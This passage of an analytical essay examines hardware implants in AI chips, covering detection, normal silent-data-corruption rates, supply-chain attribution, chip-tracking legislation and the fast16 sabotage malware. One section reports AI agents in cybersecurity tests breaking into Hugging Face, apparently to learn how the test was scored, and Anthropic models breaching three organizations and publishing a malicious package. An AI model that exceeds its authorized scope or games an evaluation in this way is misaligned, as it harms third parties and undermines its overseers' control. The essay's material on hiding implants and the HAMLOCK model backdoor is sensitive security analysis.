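An investigator has to find a circuit before working out what it does. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) estimate with commercial design tools that their circuits would add at most about 0.1% to a chip's area. Normal variation between chips would mostly hide the extra power the circuits draw, although the increase reached a few percent on one of the three chip designs. The researchers' claim that the circuits are undetectable goes beyond their evidence, because they tested the attack against a range of tools that examine models but ran no tests of the hardware, which they judged impractical. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that checking the finished silicon and monitoring the model while it runs could together be an effective defense.

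At least one published study has tested how well checking the silicon works. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes how a team led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker compared four chips with their design files in 2023. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so a colleague created small mismatches by altering the design files instead. The others then photographed the chips with an electron microscope and searched for the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

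The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all those on the three chips with larger features (90, 65 and 40 nanometers). The three it missed were on the 28-nanometer chip. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made blocks of circuitry engineers use to build a chip. Puschner called the results a cause for cautious optimism, and the team thought better images would help with the 28-nanometer chip.

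Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images three years later and came to a more mixed conclusion. Their improved method found all 40 changes but raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip. On all four chips, they also found pairs of cells that do different things but look identical or nearly identical in the images. The 2023 team had not picked its changes to exploit this, but a well-informed attacker would. The backdoored processor, which researchers designed but did not manufacture, needed only two or three such substitutions. The problem was worst on the 28-nanometer chip, and Dorschel and colleagues concluded that better microscopes alone would not solve it. Their remedy is for the designer to leave out the troublesome cell types before manufacture. Redesigning the 28-nanometer processor without its nine such types made it only 0.013 percent larger.

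Leading AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometers, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the lookalike problem to get worse as features shrink. The microscope method also destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample. A sample would be enough if every chip of the design carried the same change, but it would probably miss a change to a few chips out of thousands. Inspectors also need the manufacturer's design files, which an AI company that buys its chips does not have, and the comparison is reliable only if those files are free of malicious changes.

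A company is unlikely to grind up an expensive chip to look for an implant unless it has some reason to suspect one. The obvious reason would be a training run that went wrong, but training runs often go wrong for other reasons.

### Normal failure rates

The usual starting point is Meta's account of training Llama 3 in 2024. As Tyagi and colleagues summarize it, Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that these made up 1.4 percent of all unexpected interruptions, which implies a total of a little over 400, or about one every three hours. Google had estimated that silent corruption would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

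Newer figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks calculations while a training job is running. ByteDance used it on jobs of around 10,000 GPUs. In 35 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), the system found 18 incidents of silent corruption and traced them to 13 faulty chips. That is about 0.5 incidents per million GPU-hours, compared with roughly 0.3 in Meta's run. ByteDance's hardware may be no worse than Meta's, because most of its incidents set off none of the training software's ordinary alarms, and a company that counts only the faults that interrupt a job will probably undercount.

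Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), another group at the company, examined 23 GPUs with confirmed defects for *SDCs in the Wild*. They report that only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service. Another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months, and the remaining 40 percent after around a year. They attribute this to wear in the circuits. It is therefore normal for a chip to pass every test on delivery and develop a fault a year later, and a delayed trigger would look much the same.

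The two ByteDance studies disagree on how many defective chips standard tests catch. Lei and colleagues cite about 70 percent, while Zheng and colleagues say less than 40 percent. The figures probably cover different chips and different tests. Even at the higher rate, almost a third of defective chips would stay in service.

When a hardware fault disrupts a training run, engineers also tend to suspect the software first, because bugs are much more common, and they can spend days or weeks looking for one, according to Zheng and colleagues. In one case, ByteDance's engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The first two attempts produced a sudden spike in the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The next two ran normally, and then the spikes came back at different points. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time,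 so the engineers began to suspect a chip, which turned out to be the cause.

It took that much work to establish that the cause was hardware, and even that would not have shown that anyone was to blame. Amgain and colleagues make this point about their own attack. A failure that happens rarely and only under certain conditions looks like a glitch, so the defender has to disprove a plausible innocent explanation.

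Faulty chips can behave as if they had a trigger. Lei and colleagues took a chip with a known fault and scaled its inputs up and down. The errors appeared only within certain ranges. An ordinary defect might therefore look like sabotage to an investigator who saw a chip fail on one kind of input and work perfectly on others.

### How many extra faults would stand out?

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 GPUs for 80 days, which comes to 19.2 million GPU-hours. At the rate in Lei and colleagues' data, the number of incidents of silent corruption to expect from ordinary hardware is

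19.2 × (18 / 35) ≈ 10.

The actual number will vary by chance. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson formula,

*P*(*k*) = *λᵏe*⁻*ᵏ*′ / *k*!, where *k*′ = *λ* is the expected number.

With *λ* = 10, the chance of 16 or more incidents is about 5 percent. An operator willing to investigate one innocent run in twenty would therefore start investigating at 16 incidents. An operator who relied on Meta's figures would expect between five and six incidents and start investigating at 11. The table gives the chance that the count reaches the operator's threshold when a saboteur adds faults to the ordinary ones.

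| Faults added | Expecting 10, threshold 16 | Expecting 5.6, threshold 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 21% | 20% |
| 6 | 54% | 65% |
| 10 | 93% | over 99% |

A saboteur who added three faults would have about an 80% chance of going unnoticed, while one who added ten would almost certainly push the count over the threshold. These odds probably overstate the operator's ability to detect sabotage, since they assume that the operator notices every fault and knows the normal rate. The estimate of that rate comes from only 18 incidents. Allowing only for chance in that figure, the expected number for this run could be anywhere from about 6 to about 16, and at the high end a count of 16 would be unremarkable. Faults also recur on the same chips, so they are not independent, and the count will vary more than the formula predicts.

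Faults that only stopped the job would be easier to hide. At Meta's rate for all unexpected interruptions, this run would stop about 400 times, and that number would typically vary by about 20. A saboteur could add some 30 stoppages before the total looked odd. Larger clusters fail more often. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper mainly about data storage, repeats a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes.

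Counting is crude, though, and a good investigator would also check which chips failed and when. Ordinary defects turn up on scattered chips and, according to Zheng and colleagues, usually get worse with time. If a dozen chips from one delivery all made the same mistake in the same hour, that would look very strange even in a run with a normal total. If a saboteur had an implant in only one chip, routine maintenance could remove it without anyone knowing what it was, because ByteDance's engineers take a chip out of the cluster once they have traced a fault to it.

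It is also unclear how much harm a few faults would do. Tyagi and colleagues found that training generally withstands rare faults, but that faults in certain parts of the chip made runs fail completely even at moderate rates. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted numbers in 1 percent of the training steps of two small language models. Some faults caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training went on. Others hardly moved the loss at first but left the biggest difference at the end. These are more worrying, because many alarms look for jumps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), for instance, proposes a detector for harmful updates that come with a bump in the loss. However, *TrainSDC* corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in models with fewer than 140 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion,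 so it does not establish that a handful of faults could quietly make a leading model worse.

Delay may be the more realistic harm. Zheng and colleagues estimated that, for a fault that appears about once in a thousand training steps, repeating the spoiled training would use about 1.5 percent of the computing needed for a full run, while finding the fault by the usual method would use 29 percent. Their diagnostic system is much faster, but a company without such a system could lose far more time to the search than to the errors, and would probably spend much of the search looking for a bug in its own code.

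### Before use, during a run, and years later

If technicians find an implant before the machine goes into service, they have the device intact. Shipping records and serial numbers are recent, they can check the rest of the delivery, and with the manufacturer's help they may be able to compare the part with a clean one. They could also try to set off the trigger in a laboratory, although Dorschel and colleagues warn that ordinary testing can easily miss one that fires only under rare conditions. But they would have no record of the implant being used. As with the radios in solar inverters, they would know what the device could do and would have to infer what it was for. Its capabilities might be enough to show the purpose of a circuit that only spoils training calculations, but not that of a broad backdoor.

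During a training run, the company would normally notice symptoms before it suspected an implant. The evidence is richest at this stage because the company has its logs and checkpoints and can replay the same calculation on the suspect chip and a healthy one, as ByteDance does. It might learn exactly which results the implant changed and when, which is much closer to the evidence CISA had about Volt Typhoon. If the implant stayed inactive through months of minor jobs and began corrupting results when the company started training its most important model, it would be hard to explain as espionage.

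A company whose training run had stopped would first try to get it going again. Zheng and colleagues say that ByteDance can resume training within an hour of isolating the faulty part of the cluster, and confirm which chip is defective within another hour so that it can be sent for repair. Engineers normally need to know only which chip to remove, not why it failed. Unless someone at the company or the manufacturer had a reason to keep looking, the chip would be returned under warranty, even though it was the best evidence of an implant.

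Years later, the physical implant might be almost the only evidence left. The company might have deleted the logs and sold the servers, and the engineers who remembered the training run might have left. A routine update could have erased a firmware implant, but a modified chip would still be readable if someone had kept it. Even if the company still had the finished model, it would be hard to measure the damage from the model alone. Someone would have to know how good the model would have been without the implant, and nobody is likely to repeat a leading model's whole training run to find out.

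The sabotage malware fast16, which went about two decades without public analysis, is a software precedent for a discovery this late. A hardware implant could stay hidden similarly, but AI chips have a short working life, which makes it less likely that anyone would still be looking.

A late discovery also makes the motive harder to judge. Officials could connect Volt Typhoon to a possible war over Taiwan because the group was still active while they were worrying about that war. But if someone altered a chip design in 2026, a company trained a model on the chips in 2028, and an inspector found the change in 2032, the model would be obsolete, and the crisis or rivalry that led a government to order the change might be over. An investigator would have to work out what that government feared in 2026, probably with little access to its records.

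If an implant were discovered during a new crisis, officials would be inclined to read it as preparation for that crisis, even though its designers could not have foreseen what was coming. The mistake would be understandable, because chips with the same flaw might still be running in important systems, and a government would be right to worry about what they could do. But officials could infer little about the implant's purpose in 2026 from the danger it posed in 2032. With Volt Typhoon, signs of recent activity helped investigators connect the danger to the purpose. Investigators of an old chip would need other evidence, probably starting with who had been in a position to alter it.

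## Where was the implant added, and who would be blamed?

An AI server passes through many companies, usually in several countries, before anyone switches it on, and most of those companies have some chance to alter it. If investigators can work out when someone altered it, they can list the people who had access then. After a software intrusion, they would normally look for the same intruder in other victims' networks, but if only one chip was altered, there may be no other victims to check.

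### From design to data center

Nvidia, in California, designs most leading AI chips. Its engineers combine their own circuits with blocks licensed from other firms, using design software from a handful of suppliers. A dishonest engineer, a hacker in Nvidia's network, or the supplier of a licensed block could add a circuit to the design files. The files then go to a chip factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan. Someone there could alter the masks used to print the chips, but would have to find room among billions of transistors and understand what the neighboring circuits do.

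A packaging plant next joins the processor to stacks of memory chips, mostly from South Korea. Someone might be able to hide an extra piece of silicon in the package, though nobody has publicly reported a case. Contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards, along with a management controller and hundreds of small parts, and load the firmware. Companies such as Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro turn the boards into servers or whole racks. Freight companies, customs officers and sometimes resellers then handle the crates, and any of them could open one or let someone else do it.

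At the data center, installers, electricians and repair technicians get close to the machines and bring in a lot of equipment besides the servers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the American think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, identifies tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before installation as a neglected threat.

A circuit added early, in the masks, would be in every chip of that design, including any that the attacker's own side buys. To hit one company, a saboteur would need a trigger that recognized its training runs, or would have to tamper with the equipment later, once it was labeled for that customer. But far more people can open a crate than can alter a mask, so investigators would learn more about the target from a late change and less about the culprit.

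They could narrow down the stage by checking which other machines have the same implant.

| Machines with the same implant | Likely stage | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| All chips of one design | Design or masks | Chip designer, suppliers of licensed circuits and design software, chip factory |
| Boards from one factory | Board assembly | Factory, subcontractors, makers of small parts |
| One customer's delivery | Server assembly or shipping | Server maker, freight companies, customs, resellers |
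| One or two machines in a building | Installation or repair | Technicians, contractors, data center staff |

This works only if other owners let investigators open their machines, and some of those owners would be competitors or foreign companies. A factory that knows which customer each board is for could also alter only one customer's boards, which would look like interdiction.

### What investigators normally rely on

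Investigators attribute a software intrusion largely by matching it to earlier ones. They compare infrastructure (the servers, web addresses and hijacked routers an intruder uses), tools (malware and the code in it) and behavior, such as working hours, typical commands and choice of victims. Each is weak evidence alone, but the case gets stronger when the same intruder breaks into many organizations.

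In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a group it called APT1 to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai after studying break-ins at 141 organizations. Mandiant had watched the attackers connect to their own servers 1,905 times, and in 97 percent of those sessions they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. A single victim would probably have seen only a few of those connections. CISA's case against Volt Typhoon also depended on seeing similar behavior at several utilities.

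Intruders can plant false clues. The malware that disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a fragment that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers at Kaspersky showed that it was forged. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The forgery failed partly because the researchers had plenty of genuine North Korean malware to compare it with.

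Even if an implant is the only one of its kind ever found, investigators would have the part itself. They could measure its features to estimate what sort of factory made it, read any date codes, and work out what it would have cost to design. A custom chip suggests a state or a very rich company, whereas anyone can buy an ordinary cellular radio for a few dollars. If the implant sends data out, investigators can apply the usual attribution methods to the infrastructure that receives it. An implant that only corrupts calculations may never contact anyone, so sabotage is likely to be harder to attribute than spying, even when the two devices arrived by the same route.

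Shipping records are the next place to look, and a recent smuggling case suggests how much they can reveal. In November 2026 Bloomberg found an Nvidia rack with 72 advanced AI chips listed in a Shanghai company's filings with Chinese regulators. The company had used the rack as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. The reporters entered its serial number into a public warranty database, which led them to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. Three days later Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

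The records led quickly from Shanghai to the first buyer, then stopped at about the point where someone had a reason to hide something. An investigator tracing a tampered server would probably find a similar gap and start looking there, but the gap might only mean that someone had smuggled the server. The warranty records would also describe only the server, not the implant.

That leaves the people who had access to the hardware. Investigators can interview them and check their bank and phone records, which is slow but well understood. If the factory is abroad, though, investigators need help from a government that may itself be the suspect.

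### Country of manufacture

When officials found unexplained radios in solar inverters and modems in port cranes, suspicion fell on China because China had made the equipment. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 80 percent of a company's server boards come from China and that one of them turns out to have an implant. If Chinese intelligence altered it in a factory at home, the board is certain to be Chinese. If some other country intercepted a server without caring where the board came from, there is still an 80 percent chance that the board is Chinese. The rule for updating the odds is

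odds after = odds before × *P*(Chinese board | China did it) / *P*(Chinese board | another country did it).

The last fraction is 1/0.8 = 1.25. An investigator who started at even odds would end up about 56 percent sure that China was responsible. If only 10 percent of the boards were Chinese, the figure would be about 91 percent. But a country that wanted China to take the blame would pick a Chinese board, so the fraction would be 1 and the investigator would learn nothing.

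Evidence that the implant was added inside the factory would point more strongly to China, because Chinese intelligence has much easier access to a Chinese factory than anyone else does. It wouldn't be conclusive, though, because foreign agencies can bribe factory workers.

### Routers on their way to a customer

The best evidence of a state tampering with hardware in transit concerns the United States. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 report in which a manager at the National Security Agency described how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to targets abroad. They took them to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the agency, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. One implant contacted the agency after several months.

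An NSA catalogue published by Der Spiegel in December 2013 includes GODSURGE, a tool for Dell servers. It relied on a small piece of hardware added to a debugging port on the motherboard, and the catalogue lists interdiction as the installation method. The agency evidently could put an implant in an ordinary server years before AI training clusters became a concern.

A customer who found one of these implants would have seen an American brand on the box and possibly a Chinese factory on the label, since Cisco used contract factories in several countries. Neither Cisco nor the factory would have been responsible. Nothing in the documents indicated that Cisco knew, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco later began shipping some equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, so that an interceptor would not know who the buyer was. Interdiction depends on knowing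 the buyer, so it also suits narrow targeting.

The manager praised these operations because they "pre-position access points into hard target networks". American officials use almost the same word when they accuse Volt Typhoon of preparing for war, but the NSA report is about collecting intelligence. An outsider who found only the hardware would have had trouble telling which purpose it served.

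### The Supermicro dispute

In its 2018 story about Supermicro, Bloomberg blamed a Chinese military unit that specialized in hardware attacks. It said middlemen had approached managers at four factories that made boards for Supermicro's suppliers, first offering bribes and then threatening inspections. Very little of this could have come from examining a chip. Bloomberg credited intercepted communications, informants in Taiwan and China, and phone tracking. If the story is right, American intelligence found the people responsible much as it would find any other foreign agents.

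None of that evidence is public, so outsiders had to choose whether to believe anonymous officials or named companies. The Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. China's foreign ministry responded to Bloomberg's story by saying that China was itself a victim of supply-chain tampering. That December, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. In 2021 Bloomberg published broader claims based on more sources, which Supermicro also rejected.

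Yossi Appleboum, who made the related claim about a telecom company's server, inspected the device and concluded that someone had added it at the factory. He said Western intelligence contacts had told him the factory was in Guangzhou, and he described Supermicro as a victim. Although his account has a named source and a device he examined, it relies on unnamed contacts for the factory's location.

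A sample of clean boards can't disprove an attack on a few selected customers. But it would be strange if, after eight years, nobody could show independent experts an example of such an implant. The Supermicro case is therefore poor evidence about what China has done. It is better evidence that many people would not believe Washington if it announced an implant in an AI cluster and kept its sources secret.

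### Trackers in AI servers

The location trackers in AI servers that Reuters reported in August 2025 were meant to enforce export rules. American authorities put them only into shipments they thought might end up in China illegally, and used them to build cases against smugglers. Nation Thailand reports that American investigators had used the same technique for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

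Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but one 2024 shipment of Dell servers also had small ones inside the machines. A tracker inside a server counts as a hardware implant, although it doesn't affect the calculations.

Five people in the server trade knew about the trackers but could not say who had installed them or where along the route. Another source had seen pictures of resellers removing them from Dell and Supermicro machines. Dell said it was not aware of any government program to install trackers, and Nvidia denied installing secret ones. In *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, Nusca (2025) thought it about equally likely that the companies had or had not known. The purpose became public because officials or people close to them described it. From the device alone, a buyer would have learned that someone wanted to track the server, which a thief or a spy might also want.

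Within days, Beijing responded by accusing the United States of surveillance. Zhang and Woo (2025), in *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*, describe a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua which said the trackers reflected the "instincts of a surveillance empire" and warned that customers would "look elsewhere" if they came to see American chips as Trojan horses. The charge had some basis, since the United States had secretly put tracking devices in other people's computers. But the commentary was propaganda, and we can't tell from it whether Chinese officials privately believed the explanation about smuggling.

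### The exporter as suspect

Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip two weeks before that commentary. Schneier (2025) quotes their announcement in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. It relied on what American AI experts had supposedly revealed, and described no suspicious circuit and no network traffic. In effect, the regulators took what Americans had proposed doing to exported chips and asked whether Nvidia had already done it.

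Nvidia's reply was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes its statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. The denial is plausible, as a secret backdoor would put Nvidia's sales everywhere at risk. But it covers only what Nvidia puts in its chips, and an agency that intercepted a shipment could add an implant without the company's involvement. Beijing had another reason to raise the alarm, because Chinese officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume only about two weeks earlier.

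If a Chinese company found a tampered American chip in a training cluster, Beijing would hardly need an investigation to suspect the United States, which would rank first in both access and motive. American companies design the chips, American officials know a good deal about who buys them, and the stated aim of the export controls is to hold back China's AI. There are also older accounts of Western agencies arranging for tampered parts to reach the Soviet Union and Iran.

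Because the United States is such an obvious suspect, there is also reason to doubt that it added the implant. An American agency would know that it would be blamed and that Nvidia's foreign customers would be alarmed, so it might well prefer software, which is easier to deny. A third country that wanted to damage relations between the United States and China would find an American chip in a Chinese cluster an ideal place for an implant. Beijing would not give either argument much weight without evidence that someone else was responsible.

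Smuggled chips complicate attribution further, because they pass through more hands and their paperwork is false. The trackers went into this kind of shipment, so a Chinese owner of smuggled servers would have particular reason to suspect American authorities. It would also have reason to keep quiet, since publicizing the discovery could expose its supplier.

### Location verification

Some American lawmakers want exported AI chips to have an official way to check their location. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). China summoned Nvidia eleven weeks later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the indictment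 a week earlier of a Supermicro co-founder accused of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

Under the committee's text, a "chip security mechanism" can be hardware, firmware, software or a periodic inspection of the data center, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require one. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that a smuggler could move the evidence before a scheduled inspection.

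The main technical method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply comes back *t* milliseconds after the question, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ 100 × *t* kilometers.

A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, because the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light in the fiber. So a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that the right chip sent it, but a slow answer proves little. To prove its identity, the chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy to a closer computer. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could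 route the messages through other networks. This objection is stronger against a system without such keys.

Supporters insist that none of this involves a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes from the 2025 version only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence, a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A Chinese official could reasonably notice that this does not stop an American agency from adding either one.

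The industry's position has shifted, at least in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions.

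In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a Chinese executive who, American officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The board reinstated him 11 days later. On December 1 he told two House committees that he did not believe the relationship had compromised national security. A lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) said Huang had left his phone and other devices in a room with the Chinese executive but had no reason to think anyone had touched them. Nothing public suggests that anyone altered a chip as a result. But if an implant were found in an Nvidia design now, investigators would have to consider whether someone had used access stolen from the company to add it.

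At the start of December 2026, the bill was not yet law, and negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* notes that lawmakers would have to start again if the bill did not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A separate Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires export licenses for advanced chips going to data centers that rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

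Nvidia has meanwhile extended its own system, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install software that estimates each chip's location from network delays and other readings. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to use the system if they wanted official partner status. On November 30, Nvidia announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it to verify, for Commerce Department audits, which chips they have and where the chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips.

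A location feature that the buyer knows about is not an implant, but it could make a real implant harder to attribute. At present a chip that sends unexplained messages is suspicious, but once chips routinely respond to location requests from abroad, a malicious message could go unnoticed among the official ones. Hoefer also warns that attackers could manipulate the tracking features. A Chinese company that found a tracking feature doing more than its documentation described would have to decide whether Nvidia, the American government or an outside hacker was responsible, and it would probably suspect Nvidia or the government first. However, regular checks of which chip is where could help an owner notice that someone had swapped one.

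### Chinese parts in American data centers

American data centers have the reverse problem, since IAPS says that AI data centers depend on some components made in China. It wants the Commerce Department to map these dependencies, which suggests that nobody has fully mapped them yet. IAPS considers Chinese-made components especially risky but says products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that American AI data centers were open to Chinese theft and sabotage. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks*, a machine-written summary of the press coverage, mentions the data centers' reliance on Chinese hardware and attacks that could disable a site for months. The coverage treats the theft of AI companies' secrets as having already happened and sabotage as possible. No one had reported finding a tampered Chinese part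 in an American AI data center, so the warning concerns the opportunity for tampering.

Existing rules cover only part of this problem. The Pentagon must stop buying Chinese printed circuit boards on January 1, 2027, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article that accuses defense contractors of trying to delay the ban. The ban covers only military purchases, but most AI training happens in commercial data centers.

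If someone found an implant in a Chinese-made cooling pump or power unit, American officials would very likely blame China. They would probably also suspect sabotage sooner than they would with an altered AI chip, since a pump holds no model weights. But either part could also be used for spying. A pump's controller may be on a network that leads to the servers, and IAPS describes attacks that learn secrets from a machine by measuring its power use, which a power unit could do, though awkwardly. Russia, which IAPS also names as a likely adversary, could tamper with a Chinese-made part and expect American officials to blame China.

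### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI companies discovered that an intrusion can have an identifiable source even though no one ordered it. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which disclosed the attack on July 16. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that the agents were probably its own, taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

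Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that badly configured tests going back to April had also let Anthropic's models into three real organizations. One model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

Using the usual methods of attribution, investigators would have identified the right companies but might still have drawn the wrong conclusion. Had the victim been a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing would have had solid technical evidence that an American company's systems had attacked the lab. OpenAI's explanation that nobody had told its systems to do so would have been true but very hard to believe.

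That excuse is much harder to make for a physical implant. Someone has to design the part, get a factory to make it, and put it in the right machine, which takes money and months of planning by people who know at least some of what they are doing. If investigators confirm that a server contains an added chip, they can be fairly sure that some organization put it there deliberately.

A possible exception is at the start of the supply chain, where an agent that broke into a chip designer's network might change the design files. The factory would then print the altered circuit without knowing. The change would have to get past months of checking by the designer's engineers, and nobody has reported such an attack. Firmware is a more realistic target because it is software until someone loads it onto a chip. If an agent slipped code into a manufacturer's firmware before release, the factory would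 routinely install it on every machine. Investigators would trace the code to the manufacturer and would then have to find out whether anyone there had known.

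## How was earlier sabotage of a single strategic programme read?

Even if investigators identified who altered a chip, they would still have to explain why. Volt Typhoon's victims included utilities, phone companies and transport operators, and officials inferred a plan for war partly from that range. An implant that spoiled only AI training would have one kind of target, so its purpose could not be inferred that way. Most precedents for such narrow sabotage come from nuclear weapons programmes, and in a few cases the victim said publicly what it thought had happened.

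### fast16

The sabotage software fast16 was compiled in the summer of 2005. The first public analysis, *fast16* (2026), came out in April 2026 from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security firm SentinelOne. The name had already appeared in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked National Security Agency (NSA) tools. One leaked file listed drivers (programs that run with the operating system's own privileges) that NSA operators might find on a hacked computer, so that they could recognize friendly tools and avoid other countries' operations. The note beside fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

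fast16's own driver loaded when the computer started. Once the Windows desktop was running, it checked each program the computer read from disk for a sign that an Intel compiler had produced it, and compared those programs with 101 patterns of machine code. Where the patterns matched, it altered the code on its way into memory. Most of the changes only redirected the program, but one added block did arithmetic, scaling the numbers the program was working on.

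Scientists who doubt a result often rerun the calculation on another machine. fast16 copied itself to other computers on the local network, so the second machine would give the same wrong answer. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, one of the SentinelOne researchers, said in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) that the idea was "to drive these people nuts". The malware normally did not install itself on computers where it found any of 18 security products.

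In April the researchers knew how fast16 altered calculations but not which software it targeted. They ran its patterns against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, an American package that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese model of water flows. SentinelLABS thought small, systematic errors could slow research, wear out engineered systems or even contribute to a disaster. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis that Reversemode published soon afterwards, examined the added arithmetic in detail but could not identify the physical process the victims were simulating. Its guess was that the malware made a material look stronger than it was, so that something built from it would fail.

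Symantec's *Fast16* identified the process in May. It confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. It also found that fast16 acted only on simulations of high explosives, so an engineer simulating a car crash with the same software would have got correct results. Even in explosives simulations, fast16 acted only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and, according to Symantec, can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion, in which explosives around a uranium core squeeze it until a chain reaction starts.

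The LS-DYNA routine first checked which equation of state the user had chosen, meaning the formula that relates a material's pressure to its density. It continued only if the formula was one of three that describe explosives. It then waited until a certain quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value. Above a density of 30, it lowered the calculated stress, which here amounts to the pressure, along a slope that would reach 1 percent of the true value at a density of 60. If the slope is a straight line, the fraction of the true pressure that remains at density *ρ* is

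*f*(*ρ*) = 1 − 0.99 × (*ρ* − 30) / 30.

The pressure would be about 5 percent too low at a density of 31.5 and about 10 percent too low at 33, the density that Symantec's test reached.

David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thinks engineers would probably not have found an error of 1 to 5 percent unusual. Journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes engineers who see too little pressure, conclude that their design has failed, and add explosives to fix a nonexistent problem. But in Symantec's test, the tampered simulation showed the material compressing more than it should have, presumably because lower pressure offers less resistance. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or merely odd results. Any of these would probably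 have delayed the bomb. Albright doubts that the errors would have reached a real device.

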